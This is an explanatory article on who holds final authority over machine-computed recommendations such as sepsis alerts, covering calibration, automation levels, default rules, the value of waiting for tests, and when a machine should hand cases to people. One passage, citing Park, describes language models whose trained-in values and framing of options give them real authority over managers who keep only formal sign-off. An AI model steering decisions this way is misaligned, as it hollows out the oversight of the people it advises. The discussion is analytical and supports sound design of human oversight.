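# Human Final Authority over Machine-Computed Recommendations, and the Option to Wait

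## What does it mean to have the final say over a computed recommendation?

Hospitals, courts, banks and air-defence crews use machines to compute the probability that a patient has an infection, a defendant will fail to return for trial, a card payment is fraudulent, or a radar track is a missile. Final authority is the power to decide whether to act on this computed probability, whatever the other party, human or machine, recommends. A person with final authority can override the machine by doing something other than what it recommends. Some arrangements give final authority to the machine instead. Timing also matters, because an hour's delay may bring a test result that removes the doubt, or it may let the harm happen.

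The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm from the American medical-records company Epic Systems, has most of these parts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The program gives each emergency and hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a cut-off. A clinician reads the alert and decides what to do. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

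### From a probability to a decision

A computed probability describes the world. A decision also needs a view of how good or bad each outcome would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call the first task prediction and the second judgment. In their economic model a decision maker picks an action x while the world is in some uncertain state θ, and the payoff is u(x, θ). A signal s from the machine sharpens the probabilities of the states. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

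Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ), summed over all the states θ.

A better machine improves the first factor but not the second. In one example, a radiology report gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To choose between a biopsy and leaving the patient alone, a doctor also needs the payoff of each action in each of the three cases, six figures that the scan doesn't contain. In another example, a bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent refuses it without much thought, but if it puts the chance of fraud at 30%, it has to know how much worse it is to pay a thief than to turn away an honest customer. The answer implies an action threshold, a probability above which acting has a better expected outcome than not acting.

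Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that only people could supply the payoffs now looks dated. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that language models return proposed actions with a rationale attached, whereas a forecasting tool returns only an input to someone else's choice. The model's recommendation therefore already includes some weighing of harms. A doctor who reads "order a biopsy" may not notice this, whereas "33% malignant" clearly leaves the weighing to the doctor. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which a single screen can merge.

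### Calibration

The person with the final say needs to know whether the machine's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies. If they are, about 70% of the cases it puts at 70% turn out true. Suppose a machine gives 100 patients a 10% chance of infection and another 100 patients a 40% chance. If 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second have an infection, the machine is calibrated. If the counts are 5 and 20, it still ranks the two groups correctly, since infection is four times as common in the second, but each probability is double what it should be. A doctor who treats everyone at 30% or above would then treat the second group even though their true risk is only 20%.

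*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but one was calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the other selected 206. A model developed in a hospital where a disease is common, for example, will tend to overestimate the risk in a place where it is rare. Yet studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery.

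Calibration is also a weaker property than it may seem. A machine that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be calibrated but would help nobody. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian to expect the right probability for every possible combination of patient characteristics. A calibrated 10% therefore describes a group, and a nurse may have private information, meaning relevant facts the machine lacks, that shows one member of the group is at far higher risk. For example, the nurse may see that a patient has become confused since the last blood test.

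Staff could easily misread the sepsis score as a percentage chance of sepsis. Wong and colleagues set the cut-off separately at four US health systems, so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases at each. The cut-off was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, and at all four systems that percentage was lower than the cut-off, so staff could not safely read the score as a percentage chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate evaluation of the same alarm, used a cut-off of 25 and found sepsis in 14.5% of flagged patients. When its researchers counted every score separately, instead of counting each patient once, there were roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that treated patients for sepsis on every alert would mostly be treating people who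 didn't have it.

### Four arrangements and their defaults

The usual way of ordering the possible divisions of labour comes from work on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled machines that search for and recover objects on the seabed, and proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the purpose was to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. At level 1 the computer offers no help. The other nine levels fall into four arrangements. The table applies these to a sepsis alarm, and only its first row resembles the real alarm.

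| Arrangement | Levels | A sepsis alarm built this way | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises and a person decides | 2–4 | The alarm suggests one or more treatments, and the clinician writes any order | No treatment |
| The machine proposes and a person must approve | 5 | The alarm drafts an antibiotic order, and the clinician's click sends it | No treatment |
| The machine acts unless a person vetoes in time | 6 | The order goes out after ten minutes unless the clinician cancels it | Treatment |
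| The machine acts alone | 7–10 | The order goes out at once | Treatment |

Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what people learn afterwards. At level 7 the computer always informs them, at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, at level 9 it informs them only if its own rules call for it, and at level 10 it ignores them altogether.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer control hides the possibility of having a lot of both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already refined the scale in 2000 by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The sepsis alarm automates most of the first two stages and neither of the last two, so no single level describes it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) also treats authority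 as specific to each action, so that routine and reversible steps can be widely delegated while costly or irreversible ones need stronger authorisation. A hospital could let the machine order a blood test by itself but still require approval for antibiotics.

These objections are fair if the scale is used as a guide to design, but the book says it was never meant as one. For the question of who has the final say, the step from level 5 to level 6 still matters most, because it changes the default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing. If the person doesn't respond, an approval rule (level 5) stops the action and a veto rule (level 6) lets it proceed, even though the person has the same knowledge and the same power to say yes or no under both.

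Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Clinicians have time to examine 60 of them and judge all 60 correctly, and sepsis is equally common among the 40 they don't reach. Under an approval rule, those 40 get no treatment, although 8 of them have sepsis. Under a veto rule, all 40 get antibiotics, although 32 of them do not have sepsis. If the clinicians had time for all 100, the two rules would produce the same treatments. The choice of default therefore matters most where people are busiest, and which default is more cautious depends on which error does more harm.

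An organisation can change the default without changing the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that receive the same recommendations. In the first, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the second, the recommendations become default assignments, which employees can accept without explanation but must give a reason to override.

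### Formal and real authority

The person who signs may not be the person whose judgement settled the matter. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a worthwhile project. The superior finds out which projects are good with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who knows picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, worth αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither knows, they do nothing, which is worth zero. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, the superior can expect

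E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, the superior signs off every project, but her own judgement settles only 20% of cases. The subordinate's settles 72%, and in the remaining 8% nothing happens. When she is uninformed, rubber-stamping is her best choice, because rejecting the proposal would probably leave her with something worse. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate, because both leave the superior less able to find things out for herself. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they took no part before receiving it.

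A busy clinician with a sepsis alert is in much the same position, except that the subordinate is a machine. Park gives a reason to doubt that α is close to 1 here, even though a machine has no career to advance. Companies that sell language models train them towards values the company chooses, and customers cannot undo that training. A system that chooses which options to present and frames the trade-offs can then acquire real authority over managers who keep the formal sign-off. Park compared versions of one openly available model before and after such training, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to. The test used invented business scenarios, so it shows that the limit exists but gives little evidence of how often managers run into it.

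Formal authority still matters because it affects how hard people look for information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI identifies the organisation's best option with probability E and without effort, while the employee has to work to learn anything. In a simple version, the employee's chance of finding out which options are good is 1 − Eβ with the final say and 1 − E without it, where β measures how much the employee likes the organisation's preferred option. If E is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the chance is 60% with the final say and 20% without it. If E rises to 0.9, these fall to 55% and 10%. A better AI therefore weakens the human check under either rule, but especially when the human lacks the final say. Athey and colleagues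 draw the odd but valid conclusion that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than it could have had. These results are theoretical, but studies of people at work also find real authority shifting to the machine.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a practical test of whether a person's sign-off is more than a formality. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Requesting further checks means asking for more time before deciding.

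### Two meanings of "defer"

Writers on this subject use "defer" in two senses. Computer scientists often say that a machine defers when it passes a case to a person. In ordinary speech, to defer a decision is to put it off. The two senses can lead to opposite actions. A machine with an uncertain reading at three in the morning could hand the case to a tired junior doctor who has no more information than the machine, or it could wait for the blood test. "Hand over" and "wait" are clearer terms.

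Both the person and the machine can wait, so the choice is seldom just between one and the other. A clinician who gets a sepsis alert can treat the patient, dismiss the alert, or order a test and come back in an hour. The machine can issue no alert and compute a new score 15 minutes later. Waiting can help even when it brings no new facts. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment takes time and effort, so someone who already has a good probability estimate may still need a while to work out what the outcomes are worth.

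Epic recommends disregarding its sepsis alarm's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those early scores vary so much. Wong and colleagues followed this recommendation to wait, so they had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan, and any later score would have come after they had already met the criteria. Among the patients the alarm did catch, the median warning came 1.9 hours ahead of sepsis at Emory and 10.3 hours ahead at Oregon Health & Science University. Spending an hour on one more test would use up about half of the median warning time at Emory and a tenth of it in Oregon.

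## When is it better to wait than to act on a probability?

Waiting an hour for a blood test is worthwhile if the result could change the treatment and the benefit of a better decision outweighs the harm from the delay. Decision theory provides a way to calculate this trade-off. In the simplest case, the only choices are to act now or not at all.

### The action threshold

Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated costs H and treating a healthy one costs C, where each cost measures how much worse the outcome is than if the doctor had made the right choice. If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, because treatment harms only the healthy. Not treating has an expected loss of p × H. Treating is therefore better when

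p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) derives the same formula for programs that help doctors diagnose patients. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, and if missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, it is 10%.

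Let H be 100 and C be 40, so that the threshold is 40/140, or 0.286. A machine estimates a 0.30 probability that a patient has an infection. Treating has an expected loss of 0.70 × 40 = 28, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.30 × 100 = 30, so the doctor should treat, but only by a small margin. At a probability of 0.28, the doctor should not treat. The expected loss is large whichever option the doctor picks.

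### What a test is worth

A third option is to wait for a test. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Waiting does 10 units of harm to each sick patient.

Of 100 patients with a 0.30 probability, 30 are sick and 70 are healthy. The test is positive for 27 of the sick and 7 of the healthy, so a patient with a positive result has a 79% chance of being sick. It is negative for 3 of the sick and 63 of the healthy, so a negative result leaves a chance of about 4.5%. The first figure is above the action threshold and the second is below it, so the doctor treats the patients who test positive and nobody else. The losses are:

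- 3 sick patients go untreated, at 100 each: 300
- 7 healthy patients get treatment, at 40 each: 280
- 30 sick patients suffer the delay, at 10 each: 300

The total is 880, or 8.8 per patient, compared with 28 for treating everyone at once.

The value of information is the improvement in the expected outcome from learning something before deciding. In terms of losses, it is

(expected loss of the best action chosen now) − (expected loss if the best action is chosen after each result).

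Without the delay, the test would reduce the loss from 28 to 5.8, a gain of 22.2. The delay adds an average loss of 3 per patient, which leaves a net gain of 19.2. If the delay added a loss of d per sick patient, the total loss from waiting would be 5.8 + 0.3d, which reaches 28 when d is 74. Waiting is therefore better until the delay does about three-quarters as much harm as never treating the patient. A perfect, instant test would remove the whole loss of 28, so no further inquiry could be worth more than 28 per patient. A second opinion from a human expert is also a test in this sense, with its own error rate and delay.

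At a probability of 0.95, the same test is worthless because a negative result would lower the probability only to 0.68, still far above 0.286, and the doctor would treat anyway. Treating at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2, compared with 11.5 for waiting for the test and then treating, because the delay harms nearly everyone. Waiting and then withholding treatment after a negative result would be worse still, at 19.2.

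Heckerman and colleagues state the general rule that the value of information is zero if every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of the action threshold. In a medical example from the US National Academies, an abnormal exercise test would put the probability of disease at 0.98 and a normal one at 0.76. Many physicians would think this difference too small to make the test worthwhile for diagnosis.

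### The range in which testing comes first

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses this reasoning to divide the probability of disease into three ranges. Below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

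In the example, waiting for the test has an expected loss of 16p + 4. Setting this equal to the loss from not treating, 100p, gives a testing threshold of 4.8%. Setting it equal to the loss from treating at once, 40(1 − p), gives a test-treatment threshold of 64.3%. The range shrinks as delay becomes more harmful:

| Cost of delay per sick patient | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
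| 0 | 4.3% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 64.3% |
| 40 | 7.4% | 41.9% |
| 74 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 80 | 28.6% | 28.6% |

When the harm from delay reaches 80, the range of probabilities where waiting is worthwhile shrinks to a single point at the action threshold. Above 80, waiting for this test isn't worthwhile at any probability. As the harm increases, the upper threshold moves much further than the lower one, because delay harms the sick and a larger share of patients are sick at high probabilities.

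A wide range also gives some protection against a badly calibrated machine. If the loss from delay is 10 and the machine reports 30%, waiting is the best choice even if the true probability is as low as 15% or as high as 60%. A doctor who had to choose at once between treating and not treating would need a far more accurate number, because the best choice is different at 28% and 30%.

The method treats a test as having a fixed sensitivity and specificity. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that many tests return a measurement, such as a blood concentration, and that the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is. For the patient with a 95% probability of disease, a result would have to be about 48 times as common among healthy people as among sick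 people to bring that probability below 28.6%. An ordinary negative is only 9 times as common, but an extremely low reading might be strong enough.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with a machine's estimate of each patient's risk, then used patients' outcomes to check whether the doctors had known better. They found that doctors tested some patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test others who were predictably at high risk. Better probabilities could therefore lead to more waiting for some patients and less for others.

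A machine can also calculate the value of further measurement, but the answer depends heavily on the costs that people give it. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (Bi, Pinilla and Zhu, 2026) tested rules for deciding which chemical compounds deserved extra laboratory measurements after a first look at their effects on cells. The rule that maximised expected value selected 10,815 of 11,265 compounds (96%), including 4,419 of the 4,569 that the researchers counted as gaining nothing from more measurements. A more selective rule chose only 595 compounds, but about 35% of its choices were unnecessary, and the researchers kept their existing plan because of the uncertainty around that figure.

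Bi and colleagues conclude that predicted value alone cannot justify changing an experiment. However, of the six rules they compared, the one that measured almost everything also had the highest actual value, even after costs. If measuring nearly everything seems wasteful, the most likely explanation is that the calculation set the cost of a measurement too low or left out some other reason the laboratory cares about waste. Similarly, a hospital that undervalued nurses' time could end up with a machine that orders one more test for almost everyone.

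### Decisions that nobody can undo

The doctor has been waiting to avoid a mistake, and the reason to wait is stronger if the mistake would be permanent. In separate 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, made this argument about the environment. Once someone has cleared an old forest for farmland, anything learned about the forest's value comes too late to save it.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, works through such a case with two periods, in which a forest can be kept or cleared for crops. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest will become clear only in the second period. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, keeping it throughout is worth 320 in total, and clearing it in the second period is worth 140. If it turns out to be worth little, keeping it throughout is worth 60, and clearing it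 in the second period is still worth 140. Suppose, to complete the example, that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest now would be worth 200.

Waiting is the best of the three choices, because an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Waiting is worth an average of (320 + 140)/2 = 230, compared with 200 for clearing now and an average of 190 for keeping the forest permanently. A conventional analysis compares only the last two choices, so it recommends clearing.

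Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls the difference between 230 and 190 the option value of not developing the land yet. In general it is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the expected value and both options refer to the later decision. The first term is the result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the result of choosing before. Fisher proves that the difference can never be negative, since someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. He also shows that the formula is equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments, such as a factory whose cost a firm cannot recover if prices fall.

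Waiting can be the wrong choice even when option value is positive. If clearing the forest now yielded 240, the owner should clear it now. Option value also disappears if the owner will learn nothing by waiting, and it can be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth, such as how to count their benefits to the rest of the world.

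If a decision is easy to reverse, acting first and learning later may be better than waiting. In the earlier example of a patient with a 30% chance of infection, suppose the doctor starts treatment at once, orders the test anyway, and stops the treatment if the result is negative. Suppose stopping early also reduces the loss from treating a healthy patient from 40 to 4. Among 100 such patients, the 3 sick ones whose treatment stops by mistake add 300 to the total loss, the 7 healthy ones who get the full treatment add 280, and the 63 healthy ones who stop early add 252. The average is 8.3 per patient, slightly better than the 8.8 for waiting, because no sick patient suffers a delay. Stopping early may be possible with a drug but not with an amputation, where the doctor must compare 8.8 for waiting with 28 for acting at once.

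Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter argues that a decision about whether to postpone spending on climate change until the science improves has to account for two kinds of permanent loss. Governments cannot get back the money they spend, which people sometimes give as a reason to wait, but warming continues in the meantime and may itself be irreversible. Similarly, an infection can permanently damage a patient's organs while the doctor waits for certainty.

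### When to stop gathering evidence

A doctor who has waited for one test can usually order another. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed a rule for deciding when to stop testing, based on how strongly the results so far favour one explanation over the other. With the test from the example, each positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 9 and each negative one divides them by 9. Testing continues until the strength of the evidence crosses an upper or a lower limit, both set according to the error rates people are willing to accept.

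For error rates of 5%, the limits are about 19 and 1/19 times the starting odds. Testing can stop with a positive conclusion once positives outnumber negatives by two, which multiplies the odds by 81. On average this takes about 2.4 tests, and the conclusion is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Ordering three tests for everyone and going with the majority would use more tests and be wrong 2.8% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the doctor retested the same contaminated blood sample, so retesting it would add very little information.

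Wald's limits come from error rates, but a decision maker who wants to minimize expected loss may want limits that change as testing continues. Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988), in *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making*, say the best rule is to stop when deciding now has no greater expected loss than continuing. In their first experiment, participants imagined they were doctors choosing between two equally likely diseases, using tests that were right 65% of the time. A wrong diagnosis cost them 25 cents. When every test cost a quarter of a cent, the best rule was to continue until one disease was ahead by four results. When the price rose with each test, the best rule was to stop after two tests if they agreed, and otherwise after three. In real medicine, X-rays similarly do more harm with each further exposure once a patient has had several.

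People do not quite follow this rule. Earlier experiments had found that they accept weaker evidence the longer they have been testing, even if the price of a test stays the same, and that they sometimes decide when the results are evenly split. Busemeyer and Rapoport's data best fitted a model in which people stop once the expected loss from deciding is no greater than the total cost of all their tests, including the next one, so they count money they have already spent and cannot recover. Busemeyer and Rapoport's first two experiments had only six and four participants, although each participant diagnosed more than 1,000 imaginary patients.

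Computer programs often use a different shortcut: they check whether any single test would reduce the expected loss, counting the loss from the test itself, and stop if none would. Heckerman and colleagues explain why this can end testing too early. Suppose that the patient with a 95% probability of infection is not harmed by delay, and that each test adds 0.1 to the loss. One negative result would lower the probability to 68%, and treatment would still be the better choice, so a program that looks one test ahead recommends treating immediately, with an expected loss of 2. But two negative results would lower the probability to 19%, below the action threshold. If the doctor orders a second test whenever the first is negative, and withholds treatment only if both are negative, the expected loss falls to about 1.4, including the loss from the tests.

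The exact solution is to consider every possible sequence of tests, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. Heckerman and colleagues suggest a compromise. If no single test is worth its cost, the program ranks the tests by their individual value and then checks the best two together, the best three together, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the program recommends the first test in it and then repeats the calculation with the result. It is unclear how much this improves decisions in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease lost little accuracy by looking only one test ahead.

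### The case against waiting

Waiting is a choice not to act for now, and like any other choice it has an expected loss. If the doctor in the example leaves the patient for an hour without ordering a test, a patient who is sick will get worse, and the doctor will face the same decision with the same information. The expected loss rises from 28 to 31. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues that delay can be better only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial. It adds that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the opportunity. When a warning system reports incoming missiles, for instance, there may be no time for further evidence to arrive.

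People also wait for information that should make no difference to them. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether to wait for an election result. The businessman realises that he would buy whichever party won, so he should buy now. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found that students often violate the principle, and that this can change their decisions. In one scenario, students played a loan officer considering a mortgage application. When the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, 71% rejected the application, and when the debt was $25,000, 92% did. Most people would therefore reject it in either case. Yet when another group knew only that the debt was one amount or the other, 75% chose to wait a day to find out which. Those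 who waited then learned that it was $5,000, and 72% of them approved the mortgage. Overall, 56% of this group approved it, compared with 29% of the students who had known from the start that the debt was $5,000.

Waiting changed the decision in the other direction when the news was bad. In a scenario about signing up for a university course, 82% of students enrolled if they knew that a less popular professor would teach it. If they could wait to find out who the professor was, and then got the same news, total enrolment was 71%. Bastardi and Shafir attribute this to people assuming that information they have waited for must matter.

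A further experiment supports this explanation. Students considered buying a discounted CD player while they were unsure whether they would have to pay for an unrelated repair. About 70% put off the decision, whether the stated reason was to find out about the repair or that the shops had closed for the day. All then learned that they would have to pay. Of those who had waited to find out, 58% decided not to buy, compared with 26% of those who had waited because the shops were closed. In theory, free information can never make a decision worse on average, but that assumes people give it the right weight.

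Medical staff show a similar pattern. Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla (2001), in *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information*, sent imaginary cases to 1,206 clinicians. Among dialysis nurses, 44% were willing to donate a kidney when they knew from the start that they were suitable donors, compared with 65% when they first had to decide to take a compatibility test and then learned that they were suitable. Urologists considering surgery for prostate cancer and physicians treating chest pain also decided differently when they had to seek the information first. As a precaution, clinicians could write down what they will do after each possible result before they order a test. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, they can skip the test.

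The evidence for needless waiting is fairly good, though most of it comes from hypothetical choices. In a study by Tversky and Shafir, people put off buying a holiday until they knew an exam result, even though they wanted the holiday whether they passed or failed. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, which records attempts to repeat the research, reports that a 2021 replication found this effect again but not a related one involving gambles.

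In *Reasonable reasons for waiting*, Tykocinski and Ruffle (2003) found that many people choose to wait even when they will learn nothing. Those who waited were less confident about committing themselves, and more people waited when a longer delay was available. This waiting may not be irrational. Tykocinski and Ruffle suggest that the time helps people accept an option that is good enough but not ideal.

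Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007) tested the two explanations in *Weighing waiting*, using a version of the CD player scenario in which the shop charged $25 to hold a $120 player until the next day. Only 3% of students paid to wait when they were unsure about the repair bill, but 27% did when they already knew they would have to pay it. If people were mainly waiting for the missing fact, more students should have paid to wait when they were unsure. The result fits the low-confidence explanation better, although the study did not measure confidence directly and each group had only 40 students.

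The calculation used for a test also applies to time spent thinking about how bad each outcome would be. Suppose the doctor is unsure whether to rate the harm of treating a healthy patient at 40 or 60. The action threshold is 28.6% in the first case and 37.5% in the second. If the patient has a 30% chance of being ill, settling the question could change the decision, so a few minutes' thought may be worth the delay. If the chance is 95%, the doctor would treat in either case and should do so at once.

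## Which cases should a machine pass to a person?

A hospital can compute a probability for every patient, but it doesn't have enough doctors to think carefully about each case. The machine should therefore pass a case to a doctor only if the doctor's answer, like a test result, is likely to be worth the time it takes to get.

### The reject option

The simplest rule is for the machine to answer when it is confident and abstain when it is not. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" in the 1950s for machines that recognise written characters. In 1970 he set out the trade-off between errors and abstentions when each has a known cost, according to Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. The machine should abstain if

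(1 − probability of its best answer) × cost of an error > cost of abstaining.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and abstaining carries a loss of 15. If the machine's best answer has an 80% probability of being correct, the expected loss from answering is 20, so the machine should abstain. At 90% the expected loss is 10, so it should answer. The cut-off is 85%, where the expected loss from answering equals the loss from abstaining.

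The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. In the earlier example of a possible infection, the loss was 100 for leaving a sick patient untreated and 40 for treating a healthy one. If handing a case to a person adds a loss of 10, the machine should do so whenever treating and not treating both have an expected loss above 10, which happens when the probability of infection is between 10% and 75%. The expected loss of the better action is highest at the action threshold, where it is 28.6. If the loss from handing over a case were greater than that, the machine should decide every case itself.

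A weakness of Chow's rule is that it assigns the same penalty to every case the machine passes to a person, whether or not the person can do any better. An X-ray too blurred for the machine may also be too blurred for a radiologist.

### Comparing the machine with the person

"Learning to defer" is a family of methods that also estimate how well the person would do on each case. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a way of training such a system that leads to the best rule if there is enough data. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give that rule. The machine should hand over a case if

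P(the person is right) ≥ P(the machine's best answer is right),

where both probabilities are for that particular case.

Suppose there are 100 blurred scans, on which the machine is right 60% of the time and the radiologist 55%, and 100 scans of a rare condition, on which the machine is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 95%. A reject option with a cut-off of 75% passes the blurred scans to the radiologist and leaves the others to the machine, which gives 55 + 80 = 135 correct answers. Learning to defer passes the rare-condition scans to the radiologist instead, which gives 60 + 95 = 155. The machine is more confident about those scans than about the blurred ones, but the radiologist is more accurate on them than the machine is.

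To learn this rule, the machine needs past cases with both the true answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "hand over" to the list of possible diagnoses. Training raises the score of the correct diagnosis in every case, and also raises the score of "hand over" if the person was right. On a new case, the machine chooses the option with the highest score. The method can easily account for the person's time. If a review counts as a tenth of an error, the machine hands over only when the person is at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the machine.

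However, a person's past record may not predict well how they will handle these cases, because people behave differently depending on which cases they receive and what machine output they see. A radiologist who knows that the machine sends them only difficult scans may look at those scans more carefully.

### Measuring what people do with a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how accurate people are after they have seen the machine's probability. For a yes-or-no question, let x be the machine's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x answers correctly. A machine that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). To get the most correct answers, the machine should decide the case if

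max(x, 1 − x) > V(x),

and otherwise hand it over. At x = 0.9, for example, the machine is right 90% of the time, so it should decide alone unless people who see "90%" are right at least that often.

People who gave the machine's probability its proper weight would never do worse than the machine, since they could always copy its answer. V(x) would then never fall below max(x, 1 − x), and the rule would pass every case to a person. Selective automation can therefore improve accuracy only because people make mistakes in using the probability. Saving people's time is a separate reason to automate.

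Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading language model. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web.

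People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. When it gave an 81% chance, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by agreeing with it. People did worse than GPT-4o whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the best policy was to let it decide those statements and pass the other 45.5% to people.

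The results also favoured showing people the exact probability. Participants were right about 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%, an average of 76%. If the machine had pooled equal numbers of statements from the two groups and shown only their average probability, about 52%, people would have been right only about 63% of the time.

These calculations assume that V(x) depends only on the probability people see, not on which other cases they receive or how the machine words its message. If so, one set of measurements is enough to predict the results of any division of the work. Agarwal and colleagues checked this in September 2024 with 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

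| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
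| People decide everything without seeing a probability for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the machine's probability, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the machine is confident about are also somewhat easier for people.

Dividing the cases was 1.6 points more accurate than letting the machine decide everything, and 2.6 points more accurate than giving people the final say on everything with the machine's advice. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the machine's probability for the statements they received made almost no difference, because a probability close to 50% gives little information. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by 3.4 points.

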